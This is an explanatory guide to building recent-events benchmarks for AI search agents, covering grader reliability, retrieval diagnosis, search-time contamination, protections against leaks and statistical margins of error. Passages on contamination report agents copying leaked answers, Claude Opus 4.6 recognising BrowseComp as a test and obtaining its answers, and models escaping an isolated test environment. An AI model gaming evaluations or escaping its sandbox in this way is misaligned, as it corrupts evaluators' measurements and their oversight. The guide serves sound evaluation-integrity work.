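Suppose a model and a person each mark 400 of 500 answers correct, and give the same grade to 470. Then pₒ is 470/500, or 0.94. By chance, they would both mark 64% of answers correct (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% incorrect (0.2 × 0.2), so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.81.

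Pęzik and colleagues found kappas of 0.81 and 0.83 for LLMLagBench's grader. These indicate good agreement, but as the example shows, a kappa of 0.81 can still mean different grades for 30 answers out of 500. If most of those errors affected one system, its score could be several points too low or too high. The researchers also adjusted one of the grader's settings to get the best agreement, so agreement on new questions may be a little lower.

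### Graders that trust their own memory

Recent events are a problem for model graders, which may have been trained before the events happened. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether graders follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. They replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and wrote responses to match each version. A grader that follows its instructions should accept a response that matches the wrong reference and reject one that matches the original.

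The table shows the share of correct grades on questions from FreshQA. In the "random" column, the new reference was an unrelated answer of the same type, such as another person's name. In the "plausible" column, it was a believable wrong answer.

| Grader | Original reference | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1 to 98.0% | 64.3% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.1 to 98.9% | 69.7% | 97.2% |
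| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 97.7 to 98.8% | 93.9% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 to 100.0% | 95.1% | 99.7% |

The graders' most common error was rejecting a response that matched the new reference. In a recent-events test, this would penalise a system for finding the up-to-date answer. But the plausible replacements caused far fewer errors, and they are closer to real changes, since a town's new mayor is usually a believable candidate.

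Lee and colleagues say the weakness affects all the graders, and found that changing the instructions didn't cure it. But in their own results, GPT-5 dropped by less than 3 points on each of the four question sets. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when grading, and warns that stronger models could be worse. However, its evidence about the newer GPT-5.2 comes from tasks other than grading.

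A builder can check a grader by submitting the reference answer and the outdated answer separately for each of 100 questions about facts that have changed. The grader should accept every reference answer and reject every outdated one. If it doesn't, a model with reasoning switched on may do better, and a person should review the remaining doubtful cases.

### Failures of retrieval and reading

Once the grades are reliable, the builder can use the oracle score to find out why a system fails. The table gives OKBench results for three models of different sizes, first with the source article and then with the top three articles from each of two retrievers. Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about one day of news.

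| Model | Oracle | BM25 | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.1% | 47.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.8% | 93.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7% | 95.0% | 78.1% |

The smallest model missed 45% of the questions even with the right article, so a better retriever would have helped it very little. Some of those misses came from trouble with the multiple-choice format. The two larger models almost never had trouble reading the articles. With DPR, they scored about 17 points lower than in the oracle condition, and the 70B model did no better than the 8B model because both received the same poor articles.

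For an individual question, the builder should also look at what the search returned.

| Oracle answer | Was the answer in the text the model received? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes or no | Reading, or a faulty question |
| Right | No | Retrieval |
| Right | Yes | The model missed the answer among the other results |

With a search agent, the second row can mean either that the search engine never returned a useful page or that the agent saw the link but didn't open it. The saved log shows which happened. The builder should check the text for the answer itself rather than the source article's address.

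The third row can occur because the oracle condition is easier than a real search. The model gets one relevant article and doesn't have to decide which of several to trust. To test for this, the builder can put the source article among nine others from the system's own search results. If a system answers correctly from the article alone but not from all ten, it needs to get better at choosing between sources, and finding more pages won't help.

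## Keeping questions and answers out of search results and training data

A saved search log can also show that a correct answer came from the wrong place, such as a page that lists the test's questions and answers.

Publishing a test set can spoil it in two ways. Developers collect web text for training, so later models may learn the questions and answers. Systems that search the web can also find them during the test, which is called search-time contamination. New training data takes months to appear in a released model, but a system can find a page as soon as its search engine lists it.

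Once a test set is online, its questions and answers can appear in search results and training data even if they are based on recent events. The date window ensures only that a model couldn't have learned the answer before its cutoff. A model trained in 2027 can still learn the Halvern question from the published set, and a model trained in early 2026 can find it by searching. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) makes the same point about tests released after a model's cutoff.

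Keeping a test set private doesn't protect it forever either, because the articles behind the questions are public. The training data for a 2027 model may include the newspaper report that answers a question, even if nobody published the question. Angulo and colleagues describe five types of contamination and argue that keeping a test set private prevents only one of them, the leak of the questions themselves into training data.

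### Copies in training data

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) used a search engine and Common Crawl to look for copies of six multiple-choice tests. The share of contaminated questions ranged from 1% to 47%. Models generally scored much higher on the contaminated questions in two of the tests, ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on a third, MMLU. A copy in the training data therefore doesn't prove that a score is too high.

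Builders can now run a similar check with Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public service that searches several open text collections for test questions. The service can't rule out contamination in a commercial model, because the developer may have trained the model on other data. Testing each new model closed-book is a more direct check.

### How often agents find the answers

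Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the search problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on the public tests Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA and GPQA. Their software flagged a question if the agent retrieved a page with the test's name in its address from Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets. It flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2 to 4% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of HLE and switched to it.

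When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and repeated the flagged questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leaks added only about half a point to the overall HLE score, since the flagged questions were 3.4% of the test. That difference matters only when two systems are nearly tied. The true effect may be larger because the software could miss copies on other websites. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

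In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind EvoBrowseComp, published a more detailed study, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. It distinguishes three levels of contamination.

| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the study detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of the benchmark | A search result whose address suggests a copy of the test | Software compares the address with a list of dataset hosts, exam websites and test names |
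| Text of the question | The question's wording or source passage, without the answer | Software finds the longest run of characters that the page shares with the question and divides it by the question's length |
| Question with answer | Both on the same page | DeepSeek V4 Pro looks for long stretches of the exact question paired with the correct answer |

People checked DeepSeek's results for the most serious level of leak. On 160 questions from one test, every leak it flagged was real, but it found only 83% of the leaks. On another test, about 95% of the leaks it flagged were real.

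In the main experiment, the researchers gave six medical tests to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches they could inspect in full. The percentages below come from the study's published counts.

| Test | Year | Questions | Any level of contamination | Question found with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 32% | 2.7% |
| MMLU, medical part | 2021 | 544 | 30% | 7.7% |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 74% | 24.3% |
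| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 41% | 0.9% |
| HLE-149 | 2025 | 149 | 48% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 32% | 3.0% |

The figures for any contamination are probably too high because the address list includes common words such as "question", "quiz" and "test", which also appear in the addresses of harmless pages. The last column is more informative. MedMCQA stands out because its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which exam-preparation websites copy widely.

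The study reports that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE-149. This appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on those without any trace of the benchmark (20.8%). But the agent found the answers to only three questions, so copying them can have added at most two points. The rest of the difference may be because the questions with traces were easier for other reasons.

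Comparing the agent's tentative answers before and after a leak gives better evidence, because the questions are the same. On MedQA, its accuracy rose from 8% to 90% after it found a page with the question and answer. The 8% is artificially low because the study counted missing tentative answers as wrong, but such a large jump is hard to explain without copying.

A high leak rate doesn't always raise the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with search.

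### Why the rates don't transfer to news questions

Both studies used tests that websites had already copied or discussed, and the older medical tests had been online for years. A news test published last week should have far fewer copies, but recent tests can still leak, as the three medical tests of 2025 did.

Each leak can also inflate the score more on a news test, because the answer isn't in the model's training data. Suppose a system answers 70% of news questions correctly through ordinary search and 95% when it finds a copy of the question with its answer. If it finds copies of 3% of the questions, its score rises by 0.75 percentage points (3% of 25). At MedMCQA's rate of 24%, its score would rise by 6 points.

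Recent-events tests also need a different definition of contamination. Wang and colleagues count a question's source article as contamination at the middle level, because it lets the agent skip the reasoning that a medical test is meant to measure. In a recent-events test, the system is supposed to find the source article, so contamination should instead mean finding a page that lists the test question with its answer.

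Han and colleagues offer a more suitable criterion, which treats material derived from the test set itself as the source of contamination. The table shows how this criterion applies to the Halvern question.

| Page the agent opens | Contamination? |
|---|---|
| The newspaper report, or another outlet's copy of it | No |
| A council page headed "Who will rebuild the pier?" that names Osterlund Marine | No, because the council wrote it independently of the test |
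| A dataset page with the test question and "Osterlund Marine" | Yes |
| Another system's published search log, including its answer to the question | Yes |
| A forum post that quotes the question without an answer | A warning sign, because the post may link to a copy with the answer |

Automatic detection can mistake news articles for copied questions, because they often use the same words. Suppose the newspaper wrote, "Osterlund Marine has won the contract to rebuild Halvern's storm-damaged pier." The longest run of characters it shares with the test question covers 40 of the question's 84 characters, or 48%. A page that copied the question would share 100%. The builder could flag pages that share at least 80% and have a person read them. This would still miss translations and reworded copies, so the reviewer should also look for the test's name in the log.

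### Correcting a score after a leak

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a developer can correct a contaminated score. A multi-agent system had scored 86.81% on BrowseComp, but in March 2026 an improved detector flagged 11 of its solutions as unintended. Anthropic updated its list of blocked addresses and reran those questions with the leaks removed. The system still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and its score fell to 86.57%.

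Marking all 11 wrong would have reduced the score to about 85.9%, penalising the system for eight questions it could answer without the leaks. Anthropic did use this stricter rule for the best single-agent score, marking three newly flagged solutions wrong without rerunning them, which reduced that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Anthropic therefore corrected the scores by different rules, and the single-agent score may be slightly too low. Rerunning every flagged question is fairer, provided the builder also reports how many it reran.

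These corrections came after an earlier detector had missed the problem, so passing a first check doesn't prove that a run was clean. The OECD's AI incident monitor (2026) records that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp as a test and obtained its answers, so builders can't assume that agents find leaked answers only by accident. Angulo and colleagues also reject telling the tested system not to look for the answers as a safeguard, because this relies on the system to obey.

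### Comparing the protections

No single protection covers both training and search, and some make it harder for other researchers to find mistakes in the test.

| Protection | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Outside checking it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private answers with a grading server | Copying from the official files | Other people working out the answers and posting them | Checking the reference answers and individual grades |
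| Delayed release | Finding a published copy during the first test | Leaks in any test after the release | All checking of the questions until the release |
| Encrypted files | Search engines and training crawlers reading the official files as text | Someone decrypting the files and posting a readable copy | None for people with the key |
| Marker strings | Training by developers who filter out marked files | Search, and training on copies without the marker | None |
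| Blocked addresses | Opening known copies | Unknown copies | Exact repetition, if the builder keeps the list private |
| Saved search logs | Nothing during the run, but they expose leaks afterwards | Leaks that the reviewer misses | None, unless the builder withholds them |
| Retirement of used questions | Further use of questions that have leaked | Leaks before retirement | New comparisons on the same current questions |

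### Private answers and delayed release

With a grading server, the builder publishes the questions but keeps the reference answers private, and users submit their systems' answers for scoring. This works less well for news than for difficult reasoning problems, because anyone can look up the answer to a news question and post both online.

Repeated submissions can reveal answers too. If someone changes one answer out of 200 and the score rises by half a percentage point, the new answer must be right. The server should limit the number of submissions. It also has to be out of the tested system's reach, but isolation can fail. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models under test escaped from their isolated environment, although accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

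Keeping the answers private is a serious drawback if some of them are wrong, because developers can't show that their system was right when it loses a point on a faulty question. It also prevents people outside the project from auditing the answers. Public answers allow audits like the one behind HLE-149, which contains the biology and chemistry questions that remained after a strict audit of part of HLE removed items that were wrong, ambiguous or in conflict with the scientific literature.

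Delayed release suits a recent-events test better. The builder runs every system within a few days, then publishes the questions, answers and results together. No official copy is on the web during the test, and outsiders can check everything afterwards. When the test begins, the builder can publish a hash of the question file to prove later that nobody changed it after seeing the results.

Even unpublished questions don't stay completely secret, because testing a commercial system sends every question to its developer and often to a search company. The builder should therefore use a new edition of the test set for the next comparison.

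### Encrypted files and marker strings

Encrypting the questions keeps search engines from listing them as ordinary text, but anyone with the key can post a readable copy. Requiring people to register before downloading has the same weakness. The official HLE and GPQA files on Hugging Face had restricted access, but Han and colleagues found unrestricted copies that other users had uploaded. They also warn that more capable agents may get past simple encryption or access controls.

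A canary string is an unusual piece of text that the builder adds to every file in the test set. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This works only if developers cooperate and everyone who copies the set keeps the string. Some people who copied the HLE and GPQA test sets removed it. The string also does not stop an agent that searches the web from reading the page.

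Both measures are cheap and leave the test open to inspection, so they are worth using together. They mainly prevent accidental exposure.

### Blocked addresses and search logs

For HLE, Anthropic blocked searches and page visits that matched a list of addresses. The list includes all of Hugging Face, several homework websites, research papers and individual forum posts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read every transcript for signs that the tested model had found answers online, and people reviewed the cases it flagged. Copies of a popular test can spread this widely, and the list may not block a new copy until somebody notices it.

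Broad blocks can also remove legitimate sources. Blocking Hugging Face would have little effect on most news tests, but blocking GitHub, which hosts both datasets and software projects, could make questions about recent software flaws harder to answer. After blocking addresses, the builder should check again that the agent can open a source for every question. Publishing the list of blocked addresses lets others repeat the test, although they could also use it to find copies of the test set.

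Limiting searches to pages published before the test set went online wouldn't reliably exclude copies of it either. The date filters that El Lahib and colleagues tested let through old pages with later additions, which could include a copy.

Logs are the only protection in the table that lets the builder check what happened in a particular run. But commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of pages, which makes a complete check impossible. Publishing logs can also leak the test, because they contain the questions and often the answers. To avoid this, the builder can give the logs to independent reviewers during the test and release them with the questions afterwards.

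Few published evaluations document this kind of check. Angulo and colleagues had two people assess reports from AI developers and researchers. Of the 21 reports where the system could get information from outside its weights, only one fully described its controls against the system finding answers during the test. The two assessors often disagreed about when this category applied, so the count is approximate.

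### What three recent test sets publish

The builders of LiveNewsBench, LiveBrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp all release their questions, which helps other researchers inspect them but creates a risk for later tests.

| Test set | What its builders publish or keep | What happens to used questions |
|---|---|---|
| LiveNewsBench | Public datasets, code and leaderboard | They move into the validation set and then the training set |
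| LiveBrowseComp | Public questions on Hugging Face, with archived snapshots for repeating results | The snapshots preserve them |
| EvoBrowseComp | 800 public questions on Hugging Face | The builders plan to replace those that have become too widely known |

LiveBrowseComp's writers checked that searching for a question's text didn't bring up the answer, but that check covers only the day they made it. The paper prints several questions with their answers, so a later search for one of them could lead to the paper. *LiveBrowseComp* describes its search tools in detail but doesn't mention blocking any web addresses. Anyone who runs the test now should block the paper and the dataset page, then check the logs for other copies.

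Wang and colleagues rely on replacing questions in EvoBrowseComp, citing the leak of BrowseComp's answers into public data. Replacing a leaked question removes it from future scores but can't correct scores from before anyone noticed the leak.

Zhang and colleagues split LiveNewsBench's questions by the date of the events. Questions about the latest two months form the test set, those about the month before that form the validation set, and older ones become training data for search agents. The first release included more than 600 training questions about events from May to September 2025.

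A model trained on this material may learn to search better, but it may also learn patterns in how GPT-5.1 wrote the questions, and could then do well on a new edition partly because it follows the same patterns. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate type of contamination that new questions alone don't prevent. To test for it, a builder could have people write 50 questions about the same events in a different style and compare scores on the two sets. If the score of a model trained on the old questions drops much more than other models' scores, some of its advantage probably comes from familiarity with the test.

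## How many questions to ask and how often to renew them

A test set needs enough questions to tell systems apart, and the builder has to produce that many new ones for each edition. The right size depends on how small a difference the test has to detect and how much work each question takes to produce.

### The margin of error

A test contains only a sample of the questions the builder could have written about recent events. Suppose a system would answer a share p of all those possible questions correctly. Each question scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its score has a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

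SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With many questions, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. That distance is the margin of error. Because p is unknown, the builder uses the measured score instead to calculate the standard error.

| Questions | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin at a score of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 points | ±14.3 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points | ±5.5 points |
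| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±1.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking scored highest in LiveNewsBench's common framework, answering 169 of the 200 verified questions correctly (84.5%). With a margin of error of 5.0 points, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79.5% to 89.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each scored 82.0%, well inside that range. LiveNewsBench lists the scores without margins of error, which makes the order of the top models look more certain than it is.

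The margin matters only to readers who want to generalize beyond these 200 questions. A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), makes this distinction. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, "benchmark accuracy" refers to a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" to a broader population of similar ones. A recent-events test is almost always meant to measure generalized accuracy, because the builder will soon replace the questions. NIST also drafted a guide to running automated tests and, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. The draft recommends giving a confidence interval or standard error with each score, according to Executive Gov.

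### Small sets

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the formula above for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that it makes the margin too narrow for small tests. They simulated results for models with a chosen true accuracy and counted how often the interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious when a system answers every question on a 30-question test correctly, because the formula then gives a margin of zero.

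One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval. For a measured score s and z = 1.96, it runs between

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

| Correct answers | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 24 of 30 | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| 169 of 200 | 79.5% to 89.5% | 78.8% to 88.9% |

The choice between the simple formula and the Wilson interval matters a lot for 30 questions and very little for 200. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't say how many questions are enough for the simple formula. A builder can always use the Wilson interval, since it also works for large sets and standard software can calculate it.

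### Two systems on the same questions

If two systems answer different questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). For DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose scores are 2.5 points apart, this would give a margin of error of 7.3 points.

They answered the same questions, however, so an unusually hard question tends to hurt both and affects the gap less. Questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the gap at all. Let b be the number that only the first system answers correctly, and c the number that only the second does. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

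√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If DeepSeek alone was right on 15 questions and Claude alone on 10, the margin of error falls from 7.3 points to 4.9, which is still larger than the gap between their scores.

No pattern of answers could clearly separate these two models. The strongest evidence for DeepSeek would be if it correctly answered every question Claude did, plus five more. If the models were equally good, each of those five would be like a coin toss, and all five would favour the same model one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Any other pattern gives weaker evidence. By contrast, chance is unlikely to explain Claude's 15-point drop when the search limit rose from five to seven, because the margin would be only 8.4 points even if the two scores came from separate sets of questions.

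*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models to find out how much pairing usually helps. On most tests, the paired standard error of the difference between two models' scores was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Without pairing, it is about 1.4 times as large, so pairing gives the same precision with about half as many questions. The main examples are coding and mathematics tests, so the reduction could differ on a search test. Other people can check the size of the reduction only if the test's builder publishes every system's result on every question.

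When planning a test, the builder also has to allow for bad luck, because a real gap may look smaller than it is. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true gap that a test would detect 80% of the time:

gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(V/n),

where V is the variance of the difference between the two systems' scores on a single question. By Wang's rule, V is about 0.16 for systems that score around 80%. A set of 30 questions would then detect a gap of 20 points, 200 questions a gap of 8 points and 2,000 questions a gap of 2.5 points. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 500 questions, and a 3-point gap about 1,400.

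Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new test, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a 3-point gap. The 969 is a miscalculation, since the example's stated assumptions give 727. The calculation also leaves out the randomness in a model's answers, and including it would raise the number again.

### Asking the same question again

That randomness can make two runs of one model differ by more than the published gap between two models. Such cases partly motivated *evalci*, a free software library for comparing test results (*evalci*, 2026). Running each question several times and averaging the results reduces this part of the error.

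Miller calculates the benefit of averaging several attempts at each question, for a test where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two attempts per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More attempts can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeated attempts can help even more when comparing similar models. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that the smallest statistically significant gap between models falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, which compares the models question by question, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

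The builder must average the attempts at each question before calculating the standard error, because treating 200 questions with four attempts each as 800 questions would make the margin of error far too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to get steadier scores, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the remaining error larger.

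### Several questions from one article

The margin formula assumes independent questions, but Li and colleagues tell GPT-4.1 to write five OKBench questions from each article. If the retriever misses the article, the system may fail all five. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per article and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same article. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

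OKBench's 2,350 questions correspond to 470 articles. The paper doesn't report ρ, so the table shows the margin of error for several possible values, assuming a score of 80%.

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent questions | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,350 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1,679 | ±1.9 points |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1,306 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 783 | ±2.8 points |
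| 1 | 5.0 | 470 | ±3.6 points |

Miller measured how much the standard error grew on other tests after allowing for groups of related questions. It was 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has ten translations of each maths problem, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. If the groups were equal in size, these figures would imply correlations of about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 between questions in the same group. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore a reasonable guess for OKBench, although retrieval failures that affect a whole article could make it higher.

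Grouping questions by article may also be too narrow, because several articles can cover the same story. If the 470 articles covered only 300 separate stories, there would be almost eight questions per story. With ρ still at 0.2, the 2,350 questions would be equivalent to about 990 independent ones. The builder should therefore group questions by story. If the groups are about equal in size, the builder can average the results within each group and calculate the standard error from those averages. Miller gives a more general formula for unequal groups.

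Writing more questions from the same articles soon stops helping, so the builder's effort is better spent on new stories. If the correlation between results on questions from the same article (ρ) is 0.2, even an unlimited number of questions from 470 articles would give only as much statistical precision as 2,350 independent ones. LiveNewsBench largely avoids the problem by taking one question from each event, though several events may belong to the same war or election.

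### Errors that remain in a large set

Adding questions doesn't reduce errors that affect the whole test, such as a biased grader or a fixed share of wrong reference answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the true uncertainty was about two to three times as large as it appeared.

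The grader's effect on scores is probably smaller for short factual answers, which leave less room for judgement. A builder can check this by regrading the same responses with a second model and a second set of instructions. If regrading changes the gap between two systems by 2 points, a margin of 1 point is misleading however many questions the test has.

### What the money buys

Li and colleagues spent $2.48 writing the questions for an OKBench edition and $1.73 checking them. LiveNewsBench costs far more per question, and most of its questions are for training and validation rather than testing.

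| | OKBench edition | LiveNewsBench release |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,350 | About 1,110 |
| Questions for testing | 2,350 | 340, of which 200 verified |
| Estimated cost of models and services | $4.21 | $700 |
| Cost per question | 0.18 cents | 63 cents |
| Margin at a score of 80% | ±2.2 points if ρ is 0.2 | ±4.3 points, or ±5.5 for the verified questions |

The extra money doesn't buy precision. It pays for multi-hop questions and a second reading of the answers.

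Human labour costs more than either. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) paid reviewers $1.70 for a check that took about five minutes, or $20.40 an hour. At that rate, reading the roughly 235 questions behind LiveNewsBench's verified set would take 20 hours and cost $400. Reading all 2,350 OKBench questions would cost about $4,000, almost a thousand times as much as generating them. Checking difficulty is even more expensive in *LiveBrowseComp*, which keeps a question only if three people each fail to solve it within 30 minutes. For 335 questions, this takes at least 500 hours, or about $10,000 at the same rate, not counting the writing, the other checks and the rejected questions.

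LiveNewsBench's results offer some evidence of what human review changes. The last column below, calculated from the other two, covers the 140 questions outside the verified set.

| Model | 200 verified | All 340 | Other 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 83.0% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.5% | 69.1% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.5% | 65.6% | 73% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48.0% | 45.7% | 42% |
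| gpt-oss-120b | 27.0% | 26.3% | 25% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the six models rank in the same order on the verified and full sets. But on the other 140 questions, Gemini 3 Pro rises from fourth to second. Its scores on the verified questions and on these 140 differ by 12 points, slightly more than the 10-point margin. This is weak evidence that review changes rankings, since one large difference among six models isn't very surprising and Gemini's scores also varied a lot when the search limit changed.

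To rank systems, a builder can therefore use all the questions and accept some faulty ones. Human review is more useful for measuring a system's actual accuracy, because it shows how many points the system may have lost to bad questions. Reviewing a random sample of 200 questions is enough to estimate this loss.

### How a test set ages

Glockner and colleagues showed how well a model can answer, from its training alone, questions that once required fresh news. They took 1,548 multiple-choice questions from RealTime QA, covering June 2022 to January 2024, and collected another 660 from the same news quizzes up to September 2024. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, which has a reported cutoff of December 2023, answer all 2,208 without any documents.

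The model's accuracy was higher on the older questions and dropped sharply around March 2023, several months before its reported cutoff. Even on the newest questions, it stayed above the 25% expected from guessing. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that the newer questions may have been harder, but think the steady decline points mainly to missing knowledge.

The experiment tested one model on questions of different ages, but as a test set ages, its questions stay the same while the models answering them get newer.

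### When to retire an edition

A simple retirement rule starts with the models whose cutoffs fall before the date window. When the edition comes out, the builder records the highest closed-book score among them. The builder then runs every new model closed-book and stops using the edition to rank systems if either of these is true:

- The new model's cutoff is later than the start of the date window.
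- The new model's closed-book score is more than 10 points above the recorded one.

The highest score on LiveNewsBench's first verified set was 21.5%, so the limit would be 31.5%. The 10-point allowance is a judgement. With 200 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two unrelated models at those scores is about 8.6 points, so a larger rise is unlikely to be chance. The rise could come from better guessing rather than newer training data, but either way the edition has become less useful. Very small sets need a question-by-question check instead, because their margins of error are too wide for this rule.

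Scores from before an edition was retired remain valid for the systems tested then, because a new model's high score doesn't change what the older models had learned in training.

Quarterly renewal is reasonable, given the delay between a model's training cutoff and its release. Claude Fable 5 came out more than four months after its cutoff. With a similar delay, a model trained on all of September's news would appear in February at the earliest, so an edition about September and October, released on 1 December, should remain usable for about two months. Yearly renewal is too slow. EvoBrowseComp planned yearly updates when it was released in June 2026, but Claude Opus 5.5's training data already extend to that month.

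### Comparing scores from different editions

Suppose an older system scores 70% on the September edition and a newer one scores 76% on the December edition, each with 200 questions. The newer system may be better, or December's news may have been easier to find. Even if both editions were equally hard, the margin of error on the 6-point gap would be 8.7 points, because the systems answered different questions. Glockner and colleagues cite this problem as a drawback of renewed test sets and a reason for inventing events.

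The most reliable remedy is to run both systems on the December edition. If the older system is no longer available, the builder can compare each system with a fixed one that was run on both editions. If the fixed system scored 60% in September and 67% in December, the older system was 10 points ahead of it and the newer one is 9 points ahead, so the apparent improvement disappears. But the margin of error on this comparison is about 9 points, because it combines two gaps. Using several fixed systems can make the comparison more reliable.

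The best choice for a fixed system is a model with downloadable weights, run with the same retriever every time and a frozen corpus for each edition.

The builder can also carry some questions over to the next edition if the answers are still correct, the new models' training cutoffs predate the events and the questions haven't been published. The last condition rules out reusing questions from an edition that was published after its first test. With 50 carried-over questions, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of 11 points, so these questions are better for detecting a large shift than for adjusting scores.

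Anyone can run the OKBench software, and two people who run it on the same day will get different tests, so readers need to know which edition a score came from. Li and colleagues give every edition a signature containing the question-writing model and its version, its settings, the date and time, and a random code. They ask users to cite the signature and share the questions. The signature doesn't make scores from different editions comparable.

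### Three designs for a small team

The designs below use the costs and error rates of existing test sets, with human time valued at NeoQA's rate of $20.40 an hour. Each gap is the smallest difference between two systems that the test would detect 80% of the time when both answer the same questions.

| | Daily automatic set | Quarterly reviewed set | Expert-written set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 600 questions, two from each of 300 stories | 400 questions, one per event | 60 multi-hop questions, four attempts each |
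| Margin for one score | ±3.5 points at 80% | ±3.9 points at 80% | About ±9 points at 40% |
| Detectable gap | 5 points | 6 points | About 13 points |
| Cost of generation | About $1 a day | About $315 | None |
| Human time | 4 hours a week, or $85 | 42 hours, or $850 | About 300 hours, or $6,100 |
| Delay after the events | Less than a day | One to three months | About two months |
| Main risk | Wrong answers from early reports | Prominent events that models can guess | Too few questions to rank similar systems |

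**The daily set** follows OKBench but takes fewer questions from each story. With ρ at 0.2, its 600 questions are worth 500 independent ones. A person reads 50 questions a week, and the software checks the answers again after two weeks. The set is best for monitoring retrievers on a frozen corpus. Agents that make three searches per question would need 1,800 searches per system every day, which would cost much more than writing the questions. Scores will probably also move by a few points from day to day by chance. Combining seven days of results could reduce the margin of error to 1.3 points, but only if no stories continued from one day to the next.

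**The quarterly set** follows LiveNewsBench. The team generates 500 questions about events in September and October, waits until mid-November for corrections and has a person read each question. If the reader rejects 15%, 425 remain, and the team can drop another 25 that models answer without searching. It runs all the systems within a few days of 1 December and then publishes the questions. The team should also draw events from local and specialist sources, as well as the list of major events, to make answers harder to guess.

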